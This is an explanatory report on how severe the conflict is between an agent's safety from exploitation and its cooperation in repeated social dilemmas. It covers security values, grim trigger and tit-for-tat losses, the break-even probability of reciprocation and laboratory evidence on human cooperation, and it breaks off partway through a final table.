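# When safety and cooperation conflict in multi-agent systems: how to tell a severe conflict from a mild one

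## What safety and cooperation mean, and why they conflict

A social dilemma is an interaction in which all the participants do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does, yet each has some reason not to cooperate. Designers of multi-agent systems face such dilemmas when programs written by different people interact, such as two self-driving cars from different companies at a junction or two software agents bargaining over a price. A designer usually controls only one of the programs. If that program cooperates with an unknown partner, the partner can take the benefit and return nothing. A program that never cooperates is safe from this exploitation but forgoes the benefits of cooperation. How much safety a program must give up to cooperate, or how much cooperation it must give up to stay safe, depends on the payoffs, the length of the interaction and what the partner does.

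In this literature, an agent is "safe" to the extent that it protects its own payoff against exploitation. This is different from protecting people from AI systems, and an agent that is perfectly safe in this sense may still cause problems for everyone it interacts with. The usage comes from economics. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, took it from a 1995 paper by Fudenberg and Levine, who required a learning rule to earn at least what a player can guarantee against any opponent.

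Current language models can get the balance wrong in either direction, by being too greedy or by cooperating too readily. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several open models on three social dilemmas. Each model was trained to maximise its own reward, and the models became greedy in all three dilemmas. Agents trained this way could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that cooperated too readily at low thinking effort.

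### Two games

Suppose two agents interact over repeated rounds. In each round, they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, then see each other's choice. Both know the payoffs, but neither knows the other's strategy, meaning the rule that determines its next move from the history so far. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006) use the same setting in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, and call the other player an "opponent" without implying hostility. In this report, "partner" is just as neutral and can refer to an agent that turns out to be an enemy.

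Each player gets a payoff of R when both cooperate and P when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies two games, with payoffs between 0 and 1, that serve as the running examples here. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

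| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Agent defects | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

| Stag Hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | 0, 3/4 |
| Agent defects | 3/4, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S), defecting earns 1/4 more whatever the partner does. In the Stag Hunt, R is larger than T, so defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating. The only reason to defect is fear that the partner will. In a single Stag Hunt with these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate.

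The natural unit for comparing games is R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation, which is 1/2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3/4 in the Stag Hunt. In this unit, the gain from exploiting a cooperator is g = (T − R)/(R − P), and the loss from cooperating with a defector is ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P). Both equal 1/2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, ℓ is 1/3 and g is −1/3, because a player gets a lower payoff from exploiting a cooperator than from cooperating with one.

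### Security value and ε-safety

An agent's security value v is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. Each of the agent's strategies has a minimum expected payoff across all the strategies its partner could play, and v is the largest of these minimums.

To find v in a single round, let the agent cooperate with probability α. Against a partner that defects it expects

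αS + (1 − α)P = P − α(P − S).

Against a partner that cooperates, the agent expects a payoff of at least 3/4 in both games, so a partner that defects is the worst case. The agent maximizes its worst-case payoff by setting α = 0, which gives v = P = 1/4. Any cooperation lowers this guarantee by α(P − S), which is α/4 here.

A strategy is ε-safe if its expected payoff never falls more than ε below v, whatever the opponent does. In a single round, this limits α, the probability of cooperating, to at most ε/(P − S), or 4ε. An agent willing to lose 0.05 can therefore cooperate with probability at most 0.2, and an agent willing to lose nothing must always defect. The cap is the same in the Stag Hunt, even though both players would rather cooperate there, because it depends only on how much an agent loses by cooperating with a defector.

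The other aim is to do as well as possible with a partner that will keep cooperating only if the agent cooperates first. This requires α = 1, which exposes the agent to a loss of 1/4, its entire security value. No intermediate value of α avoids the trade-off, because exposure rises in proportion to cooperation, which is why Roman and colleagues describe the trade-off in the first round as "fairly stark".

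When the Prisoner's Dilemma is played only once, a self-interested agent has no reason to risk cooperating, because its partner will have no later chance to reciprocate. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyzes learning agents and finds that mutual defection is the only stable outcome of the one-shot game, however much the agents experiment.

### What repetition changes

The discount factor δ (some papers write γ) is the weight of the next round relative to the present one, or equivalently the chance that there is a next round. If δ is read as a chance, the expected length of the game is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) had language models play a repeated game of trust and varied δ from 0.70 to 0.95, so the expected length ranged from 3.3 rounds to 20. At δ = 0.9, a steady payoff is worth ten times its amount per round. Lasting cooperation in the Prisoner's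 Dilemma is then worth 7.5 and lasting defection 2.5, while one round of cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff by 0.25.

Those sums favour cooperation only if the partner responds to it. A reciprocating partner answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The best-known example, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger is harsher. It cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. Roman and colleagues analyse a more suspicious type of partner. In their simplest case, it starts by defecting and cooperates only after the agent has cooperated, so the agent must accept a loss before it can gain anything.

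Repeating the game does not eliminate defection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* also covers a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between learners that remember one round. Always defecting is stable under all conditions, and unconditional cooperation is never an equilibrium. Grim trigger is stable only when the discount factor is between a lower and an upper bound.

### Where the two aims came from

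The idea of ε-safety comes from a problem unrelated to cooperation. Programs that model an opponent and play the best reply to the model can do arbitrarily badly when the model is wrong. Programs that only play safe can also do poorly. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the safe strategy is to choose at random, which nobody can beat on average, but the random player finished 20th in a tournament of 25 programs. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed letting the program act on its model but choose only among ε-safe strategies, adjusting ε as results come in. When they added this method to the 24 other programs, it raised the scores of 15 by a statistically significant amount and lowered none significantly.

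This is good evidence that limited risk can beat both extremes, but it comes from a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is no surplus to share. The proof of the guarantee also covers only games repeated without end, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) point out in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

Cooperation entered with Powers and Shoham, who asked what one should demand of an agent that learns while it plays. For any margin ε, after enough rounds and with high probability, they wanted three things:

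- Targeted optimality: against a chosen class of opponents, the agent's average payoff comes within ε of the best possible reply to the opponent it actually faces.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the agent comes within ε of what it would earn in an efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
- Safety: against anyone at all, the agent comes within ε of its security value.

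Powers and Shoham base their case for going beyond safety on tit-for-tat. Under an older standard in game theory, a learner must do as well as the best fixed action would have done against the moves the opponent actually made. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, only constant defection meets that standard, because the comparison holds the opponent's moves fixed even though the agent's own behaviour provoked them. With the payoffs Powers and Shoham used (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), constant defection against tit-for-tat earns about 1 per round in the long run, while constant cooperation earns 3.

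Powers and Shoham could demand both safety and cooperation, even though the two conflict, because they judged an agent by its average payoff over a long game. A few rounds of exploitation barely change that average. For an agent that discounts the future, however, early losses count most. Powers and Shoham's algorithm also targets only opponents that draw every move from one fixed distribution, which excludes tit-for-tat.

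### The claim, and a way to measure it

Roman and colleagues use the length of the game to argue that the trade-off between safety and cooperation is unavoidable but "not severe". Since cooperation with a responsive partner earns more than the security value, the agent can risk the surplus in later rounds, and a small initial stake grows into full cooperation. The total payoff lost by opening cautiously stops growing after a certain point, while the gains from cooperation continue until the game ends.

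Testing this requires a numerical measure of severity. Roman and colleagues provide the components of one by scoring a strategy twice, once against the worst possible adversary and once with a partner that rewards cooperation. The safety lost is how far the first score falls below the best any strategy could achieve against such an adversary, and the cooperation lost is how far the second falls below the best any strategy could achieve with such a partner. In *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019) likewise measured two losses separately, those below the security value against arbitrary opponents and those below a fair bargain between copies of the same agent.

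Averaging each shortfall per round and dividing it by R − P makes the shortfalls comparable across games. The conflict is severe if every strategy that keeps one shortfall small leaves the other large, and mild if some strategy keeps both small. Severity is a matter of degree with no natural cutoff, but the range is wide. The table shows the shortfalls for three simple strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, without discounting and with tit-for-tat as the rewarding partner.

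| Agent's strategy | Safety lost over 2, 10 and 100 rounds | Cooperation lost over 2, 10 and 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 90%, 99% |
| Always cooperate | 50%, 50%, 50% | 25%, 5%, 0.5% |
| Tit-for-tat | 25%, 5%, 0.5% | 25%, 5%, 0.5% |

An agent that plays tit-for-tat can lose at most 1/4 in total to any adversary, because it stops cooperating after the first betrayal and a partner must let it win a round before betraying it again. Over 100 rounds, that loss is negligible. Its only loss in cooperation is the profit it passes up by not betraying its partner in the last round. Over two rounds, it gives up 1/4 in safety and 1/4 in cooperation. These examples fit the claim that the conflict shrinks as the game gets longer but never reaches zero.

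The table makes the claim look stronger than it is, though, because it assumes a convenient partner, tit-for-tat. If the partner instead plays suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies, an agent playing tit-for-tat ends up taking turns with it at exploiting and being exploited. The agent averages 1/2 instead of 3/4, losing half the gain from cooperation however long they play. In a later paper, *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham observed that no learner can do its best against both grim trigger and a partner that cooperates unconditionally, because only a defection tells them apart, and a single defection against grim trigger ends cooperation for good.

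The formal result of Roman and colleagues includes a condition of this kind. An agent can achieve the small loss they calculate if its partner reciprocates each round's cooperation in the next round, in fixed proportion. They also acknowledge that a self-interested partner could hold the agent to less than a fair share, as long as the agent still gets slightly more than its security value. Longer games don't reliably help with real systems either. In the trust game of *Interactive Benchmarks*, most of the language models earned the most when the expected length was about 13 rounds, and games longer than that helped some models and hurt others.

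Whether an agent can recover from a betrayal also depends on the payoffs. With S = 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gains twice as much from one round of mutual cooperation as it loses from a betrayal. If S is −10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the agent loses 10.25 from a single betrayal and needs 21 rounds of mutual cooperation to recover it. But at δ = 0.9, all future gains from cooperation are worth less than 5 in total, so the agent never recovers the loss.

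## Calculating the price of cooperation from payoffs and discounting

Two quantities measure how severe the conflict is in a given game: the most an agent can lose by cooperating, and how likely the partner must be to reciprocate for the risk to be worth taking. Both follow from the four payoffs and δ.

The calculations use discounted averages, as *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) does. The discounted average is 1 − δ times the sum of the payoffs from all rounds, with each payoff multiplied by δ once for every earlier round. A steady payoff of x has a discounted average of x, so discounted averages can be compared directly with R and P. A payoff received only in the first round counts for 1 − δ of its value, or a tenth at δ = 0.9. If δ is the chance of another round, the discounted average is the expected total divided by the expected number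 of rounds.

On this scale, the security value is still P, which the agent can guarantee by always defecting.

### The most that grim trigger can lose

Suppose an agent plays grim trigger and its partner defects in the first round. The agent gets S once. From then on it defects, so its payoff can't fall below P, and it gets exactly P if the partner also keeps defecting. Its discounted average is

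(1 − δ)S + δP = P − (1 − δ)(P − S).

The agent falls short of its security value by (1 − δ)(P − S). No partner can do more damage by waiting, because every round of mutual cooperation before the betrayal pays the agent more than P. Dividing by R − P gives (1 − δ)ℓ, the loss as a share of the gain from cooperation. (This result and the one for tit-for-tat below are worked out here from the payoffs, not taken from a published source.)

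In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where ℓ = 1/2, a player using grim trigger risks 25% of the gain from cooperation at δ = 0.5, 5% at δ = 0.9 and 0.5% at δ = 0.99. This share approaches zero as δ approaches 1 for any ℓ, but a larger ℓ requires a longer game to reach the same share. To keep the loss at or below 1% of the gain, the expected length must be at least 50 rounds if ℓ is 1/2 and 1,000 rounds if ℓ is 10.

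Repetition also lets an ε-safe agent cooperate more. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger's worst-case loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. An agent willing to lose that much can therefore cooperate with certainty in the first round, instead of with probability 0.2 as in a one-round game. This holds only if ε limits the average loss per round. The total loss from one betrayal is 0.25 at any discount factor, so a longer game doesn't help a designer who can't accept losing 0.25 even once.

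Grim trigger limits its losses by never forgiving, so even an accidental defection by a well-meaning partner costs both sides all later cooperation.

### How a partner can exploit tit-for-tat repeatedly

Tit-for-tat starts cooperating again as soon as its partner does, which lets the partner betray it more than once. Suppose the partner defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones. Tit-for-tat copies each move a round late, so it cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Its payoffs are S, T, S, T and so on, with a discounted average of (S + δT)/(1 + δ). The shortfall below P is

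[(P − S) − δ(T − P)]/(1 + δ).

In each cycle, the agent loses P − S and gains T − P one round later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it loses 1/4 and gains 3/4, so it earns more than its security value against a partner that alternates. The most harmful partner is then one that always defects, and the worst-case loss is (1 − δ)(P − S), the same as grim trigger's.

These two patterns are the only ones to check. A hostile partner always defects when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, because cooperating would give the agent R instead of S. When tit-for-tat is about to defect, the partner can either defect too, which holds the agent to P, or cooperate so that it can betray the agent again in the next round. Alternating does more harm than constant defection if δ(P − S) is greater than T − P.

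As δ approaches 1, the loss from alternation approaches (2P − T − S)/2. Tit-for-tat is therefore safe in a very long game only if T + S ≥ 2P, or equivalently ℓ ≤ 1 + g. Otherwise, the partner can hold the agent below its security value for as long as the game lasts. With g = 1/2 and ℓ = 10, increasing δ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces grim trigger's worst-case loss from 100% of the gain from cooperation to 10%, but reduces tit-for-tat's worst-case loss only from 455% to 428%.

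The usual definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't rule this out. *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016) gives the standard conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, and notes that 2P may be greater or less than T + S. Economists have also run experiments with payoffs that fail the condition. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveyed 15 laboratory studies, and one game in its data had g = 1 and ℓ = 8.

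The literature often describes tit-for-tat as safer than this. Roman and colleagues, for example, repeat the political scientist Robert Axelrod's explanation that the strategy did well in his tournament partly because it "is not exploitable after the first move". *Evolutionary games on graphs* similarly claims that nobody can exploit tit-for-tat over long periods, because an opponent must give back its extra income before tit-for-tat will cooperate again.

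Those claims are correct about the difference between the two players' payoffs. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) proves that in any symmetric two-player, two-action game, no opponent can finish ahead of tit-for-tat by more than the largest payoff difference possible in one round. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) shows that when such games are infinitely repeated, tit-for-tat makes the two players' expected payoffs equal. But equal payoffs can both be low. If the partner alternates between cooperating and defecting in a very long game, each player averages (T + S)/2, and if that is less than P, both would have done better if both had always defected.

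A self-interested partner has no reason to alternate when T + S < 2P, because it would earn more by defecting every time. A hostile partner might accept the lower payoff, and safety defined as a security value has to cover hostile partners too. Alternation can also arise by accident. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes can get stuck taking turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates.

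### The break-even probability

An agent that is sure to meet a defector shouldn't accept even a small loss, so a small worst-case loss isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The agent also needs to know how much it gains if the partner reciprocates. The break-even probability p* combines the loss and the gain.

The calculation is simplest if P is 0 and R is 1, so that the gain from mutual cooperation is one unit. T then becomes 1 + g and S becomes −ℓ. Dal Bó and Fréchette use this scale to compare experiments with different payoffs. They found that the original scale had no statistically significant effect on how people played in the games they tested.

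Suppose the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects, and the agent chooses between the same two strategies. These are the agent's discounted averages:

| Agent's strategy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1 | −(1 − δ)ℓ |
| Always defect | (1 − δ)(1 + g) | 0 |

If the partner plays grim trigger, an agent that always defects earns 1 + g once and nothing afterwards. It would earn 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g) more by cooperating. If the partner always defects, the agent loses (1 − δ)ℓ by cooperating.

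Let p be the probability that the partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating pays if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss:

p[1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g)] ≥ (1 − p)(1 − δ)ℓ.

Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = (1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

In words, p* is the loss from cooperating with a defector divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from cooperating with a reciprocator. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) derives the same ratio. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) treats it as the probability a player must assign to facing a reciprocator to be indifferent between the two strategies. The paper calls it the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting, because always defecting is the better choice at any lower probability.

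The formula leaves out infinitely many other strategies. Blonski and Spagnolo justify using grim trigger to represent cooperation on the grounds that all strategies that cooperate until the partner defects earn the same amount with one another, and none does better than grim trigger against a partner that always defects. Tit-for-tat gives the same p* because it plays exactly like grim trigger against such a partner, so both players earn the same payoffs. The two strategies differ only against a partner that returns to cooperation, such as the alternating one.

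### How long the game must be

If δ is too low, cooperating doesn't pay even with a partner that is certain to reciprocate. The gain from cooperating with grim trigger, 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g), is zero when

δ = g/(1 + g), or (T − R)/(T − P) in the original payoffs.

Below this threshold, an agent earns more by betraying a grim-trigger partner than by cooperating with it, so two grim-trigger players can't sustain cooperation. The formula for p* no longer applies, and Dal Bó and Fréchette set p* to 1. At the threshold, p* is also 1, and it falls as δ rises further.

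A higher threshold marks the point at which cooperating pays with a partner that is only 50% likely to reciprocate. Setting p* to 1/2 makes the possible loss equal to the possible gain, which happens when

δ = (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ), or (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

*Prisoners' Other Dilemma* (Spagnolo and Blonski, 2003) proposed a critical discount factor of this kind because standard models of cartels and informal contracts ignored what a player receives when the other cheats. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels) later derived a critical value from a set of axioms. In that paper's experiment, cooperation matched this value's predictions when the standard threshold's predictions differed.

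Both thresholds are easier to read as expected lengths. Since the expected length N is 1/(1 − δ), the lower threshold is a game of 1 + g rounds and the higher one is a game of 1 + g + ℓ rounds. The formula for p* also becomes shorter:

p* = ℓ/(N − 1 − g + ℓ).

With this report's rearrangement, a designer can start from a belief about how likely the partner is to reciprocate and work out how long the interaction must be expected to last for cooperation to be worthwhile. If the partner is 10% likely to reciprocate, cooperating is worthwhile once the expected length reaches 1 + g + 9ℓ rounds. With g = 1/2, that is 6 rounds if ℓ is 1/2 and 91.5 rounds if ℓ is 10.

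The value of 1/2 comes from risk dominance, a game theory concept that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988. In a game with two options, a strategy is risk dominant if it is the best response to a partner equally likely to choose either. The equal odds represent a player who has no idea what the other will do. Game theorists have disagreed about how much weight risk dominance deserves. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, but Blonski and Spagnolo note that Harsanyi reversed that priority in a later theory.

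The threshold can also be justified without assuming a 50% belief. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, shows that above the threshold there is an equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs and imperfect observation of the other player's moves. In this equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and randomise otherwise. If a designer has evidence about the partner, though, p* is more useful than either threshold, because the designer can compare it directly with an estimate.

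### Worked examples

The table applies the formulas above to the Prisoner's Dilemma with g = 1/2 and to the Stag Hunt. Each cell gives grim trigger's worst-case loss as a share of the gain from cooperation, followed by p*.

| Game | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ at which p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, ℓ = 1/2 | 25%; 0.50 | 5%; 0.056 | 0.5%; 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, ℓ = 2 | 100%; 0.80 | 20%; 0.19 | 2%; 0.020 | 0.71 |
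| Prisoner's Dilemma, ℓ = 10 | 500%; 0.95 | 100%; 0.54 | 10%; 0.092 | 0.91 |
| Stag Hunt, ℓ = 1/3 | 17%; 0.20 | 3.3%; 0.034 | 0.33%; 0.003 | 0 |

With the payoffs used by Roman and colleagues (ℓ = 1/2), the conflict is mild at δ = 0.9. The agent risks 5% of the gain from cooperation, and the risk is worth taking if more than about one partner in 18 reciprocates. Raising ℓ to 10 makes the conflict severe at the same discount factor. One betrayal then loses the agent as much as ten rounds of mutual cooperation would have gained, and the agent should cooperate only if the partner is more likely than not to reciprocate. At δ = 0.99 the required probability falls to about 9%, which is still higher than the one in 18 required in the original game at δ = 0.9.

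When the game is long and the worst-case loss, (1 − δ)ℓ, is small, the gain from cooperating with a reciprocator is close to one unit, so p* is approximately equal to the loss. A designer can therefore use (1 − δ)ℓ as a quick estimate of p*, but the estimate becomes inaccurate when it is large. With ℓ = 10 and δ = 0.9, for example, the estimate is 1 but p* is only 0.54.

In the Stag Hunt, g is negative, so the game needs no minimum length. Repetition reduces the break-even probability from 50% in a single round to about 3.4% at δ = 0.9. This is because an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gains only R − T, or 1/4, in a single round, but in a repeated game it also keeps the benefit of mutual cooperation in every later round.

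These figures assume that a reciprocating partner cooperates in the first round. The suspicious partner that Roman and colleagues analyse opens with a defection, so it is indistinguishable from a constant defector in that round. To tell the two apart, the agent must cooperate in the first two rounds. Against a constant defector, the agent loses ℓ twice, for a discounted average loss of (1 − δ²)ℓ. With a suspicious reciprocator, it loses ℓ once and gains one unit in each later round, for a discounted average of δ − (1 − δ)ℓ.

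At δ = 0.9 and ℓ = 1/2, the loss is 0.095 and the gain is 0.85, so the break-even probability is about 0.10 instead of 0.056. That is still a mild conflict. If ℓ is 10, the gain is −0.1, and the agent would do better to always defect even if it were certain the partner would reciprocate.

### How each payoff changes the price

The four payoffs have unequal effects on p*. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma at δ = 0.9, p* is 0.056. The next table shows what happens when one payoff changes by 1/8 in the direction that makes cooperation less attractive. (These figures are also calculated here.)

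| Change | g | ℓ | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| T rises from 1 to 9/8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.057 |
| R falls from 3/4 to 5/8 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.077 |
| S falls from 0 to −1/8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.081 |
| P rises from 1/4 to 3/8 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.107 |

The temptation payoff T has the smallest effect, because the agent can collect it only once from a partner that reciprocates. T matters much more when the game is barely long enough to sustain cooperation. At δ = 0.9, p* rises to 1 as g approaches its limit of 9. In longer games, g has almost no effect.

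A lower S raises p* almost in proportion to ℓ, because the agent has more to lose to a defector. A lower R makes cooperation less valuable, so both the temptation and the possible loss become larger relative to it.

The mutual-defection payoff P has the largest effect here because raising it both increases how much a betrayed agent loses relative to mutual defection and reduces how much successful cooperation adds. Two bargaining agents with good alternatives to a deal, for instance, need more confidence in each other than two agents with poor alternatives.

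An experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette shows the effect of R over a wider range. They held T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and gave different groups of subjects an R of 32, 40 or 48. The thresholds and break-even probabilities are as they report them, except that p* = 1 stands for a game in which grim trigger is never the best reply.

| R | δ = g/(1 + g) | δ at which p* = 1/2 | p* at δ = 0.5 | p* at δ = 0.75 |
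|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

At δ = 0.75, all three games are long enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, but a player needs to be 81% confident that the partner will cooperate if R is 32, compared with 16% if R is 48.

The experiment also shows why distance from the lower threshold is a poor measure of severity. With R = 48 and δ = 0.5, δ is 0.42 above the threshold, compared with 0.35 for R = 40 and δ = 0.75. By that measure the first game looks more favourable to cooperation, but its p* is higher, at 0.38 against 0.27. Dal Bó and Fréchette give this comparison as a reason to use p* instead.

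### Why the sucker's payoff matters

The lower threshold, g/(1 + g), doesn't contain S or ℓ. A designer who checked only that threshold would judge the Prisoner's Dilemma equally suitable for cooperation whether a betrayed player loses half a unit or ten.

S is missing because an equilibrium test assumes that the partner will cooperate, then checks whether the agent could gain by betraying it. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator never receives S, so its value makes no difference. The test establishes that cooperation can continue once both players expect it. But an agent facing an unknown partner must first decide whether to expect cooperation, and it receives S if it cooperates and the partner does not.

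Andres makes the connection explicit with a formula that gives the necessary discount factor for any belief p about the partner. In terms of g and ℓ, it is

δ = [ℓ + p(g − ℓ)] / [ℓ + p(1 + g − ℓ)].

The formula gives the lower threshold at p = 1, where ℓ cancels out, and the higher one at p = 1/2. For any belief strictly between 0 and 1, a lower S raises the discount factor the agent needs.

Even a little doubt about the partner makes the required δ depend on S again. Andres suggests 0.9 as a plausible belief for players who can talk before the game, since talking reduces their uncertainty without removing it. With g = 1/2, an agent that is certain of its partner needs a δ of 0.33, whatever ℓ is. An agent that is 90% sure needs 0.36 if ℓ is 1/2 and 0.62 if ℓ is 10.

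The games in the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette include three that differ only in ℓ. All have g = 1 and δ = 0.75, which is above the lower threshold of 0.5, so an equilibrium test gives the same result for all three. The formula gives a p* of 0.11 when ℓ is 0.25, 0.33 when ℓ is 1 and 0.80 when ℓ is 8, and the survey singles out the last game as one in which people rarely cooperated.

The formula for p* assumes that a betrayed agent can keep playing and earn P in every later round. It also needs a realistic S. A designer who sets S from the usual loss in a failed exchange, and leaves out a rarer but much larger loss, will underestimate ℓ and p* by nearly the same factor in a long game.

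## Estimating how likely a partner is to cooperate

To use the break-even probability, a designer also needs an estimate of how many partners reciprocate. For human partners, the best evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people play for money.

### First-round cooperation in 15 papers

For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of δ, g and ℓ, 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. In each repeated game, two people played the same Prisoner's Dilemma and saw each other's moves. After every round, the game ended with a known probability of 1 − δ. Participants then began a new game, usually with someone else, and everyone had the chance to play at least seven games.

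The survey focuses on first-round choices, which can't be reactions to the current partner. The table shows how many percentage points the share of people cooperating in the first round rises or falls when one feature of the game changes.

| Change | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| g rises by 1 | −8 | −12 | −16 |
| ℓ rises by 1 | −6 | −8 | −14 |
| δ rises by 0.1 | +2 | +5 | +9 |

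All three effects grow as people gain experience, and the effect of δ grows the most. The figures for the fifteenth game are less certain, because fewer than half of the participants played fifteen games.

Dal Bó and Fréchette also used their estimates to predict cooperation when g and ℓ are both 1/2, as in the running example. The values of p* in the next table come from the formula in the previous section.

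| δ | p* | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 1 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 0.06 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time, almost regardless of how long they can expect to play. This helps explain why early experiments found little effect of repetition. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had each participant play only one game per treatment, and cooperation rose from 19% to 36% over the same range of δ.

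At δ = 0.895, the estimate doesn't need to be precise, because whether 62% or 81% of partners cooperate, the share is at least ten times what the agent needs. At δ = 0.5, the estimate for experienced players is almost exactly p*, so a small error could reverse the decision.

Two-thirds of the choices come from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-authored, but the two report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

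### Why people defect when cooperation could last

Economists often assume that players will cooperate if cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that δ is at or above the lower threshold from the previous section. In the first round of the seventh game, 49% of people cooperated when this condition held, compared with 14% when it didn't, so about half still defected when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

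The higher threshold, at which p* is 1/2, predicts cooperation only slightly better. Above it, an average of 56% cooperated in the seventh game and 63% in the fifteenth. Three of the games had δ = 0.9 and passed both thresholds, yet first-round cooperation in the seventh game ranged from 30% to 87% among them.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium in these games, so the outcome depends on what players expect of each other. People seem to form these expectations from experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that participants were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, even though they were probably playing someone else. They were also 6 points more likely to cooperate after a 15-round game than after a five-round game. If beliefs start close to p*, a few early encounters could therefore lead two similar groups to opposite outcomes.

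Cooperation varies more smoothly with p* itself. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, fitted a curve to the part of the survey's data that covers games 16 to 20, with 996 people in 18 treatments. It gives these predictions for experienced players:

| p* | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 37% |
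| 0.69 | 24% | 16% |

A high p* therefore makes cooperation harder to justify, because the agent needs more confidence that its partner will cooperate and has reason to expect that the partner is less likely to. When p* is 0.33, 50% of people open with cooperation, which is more than enough to make cooperating worthwhile. When p* is 0.69, only 24% do, which is far too few.

The curve also shows that an estimate near the break-even point can be fragile. At p* = 1/2, the curve must lie between 24% and 50%, whereas the survey's estimate for the running example at δ = 0.5 was 50%. The data also don't prove that p* is the best predictor. The distance between δ and the higher threshold predicts cooperation about as well, and the two measures are so closely correlated in past experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not separate them.

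### How many partners reciprocate

First-round cooperation is only a rough guide to how many partners will reciprocate. A partner who cooperates at first may defect in the second round. One who starts by defecting may be playing suspicious tit-for-tat, in which case they will cooperate once the agent has.

In a later experiment that the survey includes, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people to specify their whole strategy. The games had the same g and ℓ as the previous section's games with R = 32 or R = 48.

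| R | δ | p* | Grim trigger or tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 1 | 11% | 14% | 53% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 20% | 12% | 47% |
| 32 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 56% | 7% | 14% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 31% | 0% | 22% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 55% | 3% | 25% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 65% | 0% | 12% |

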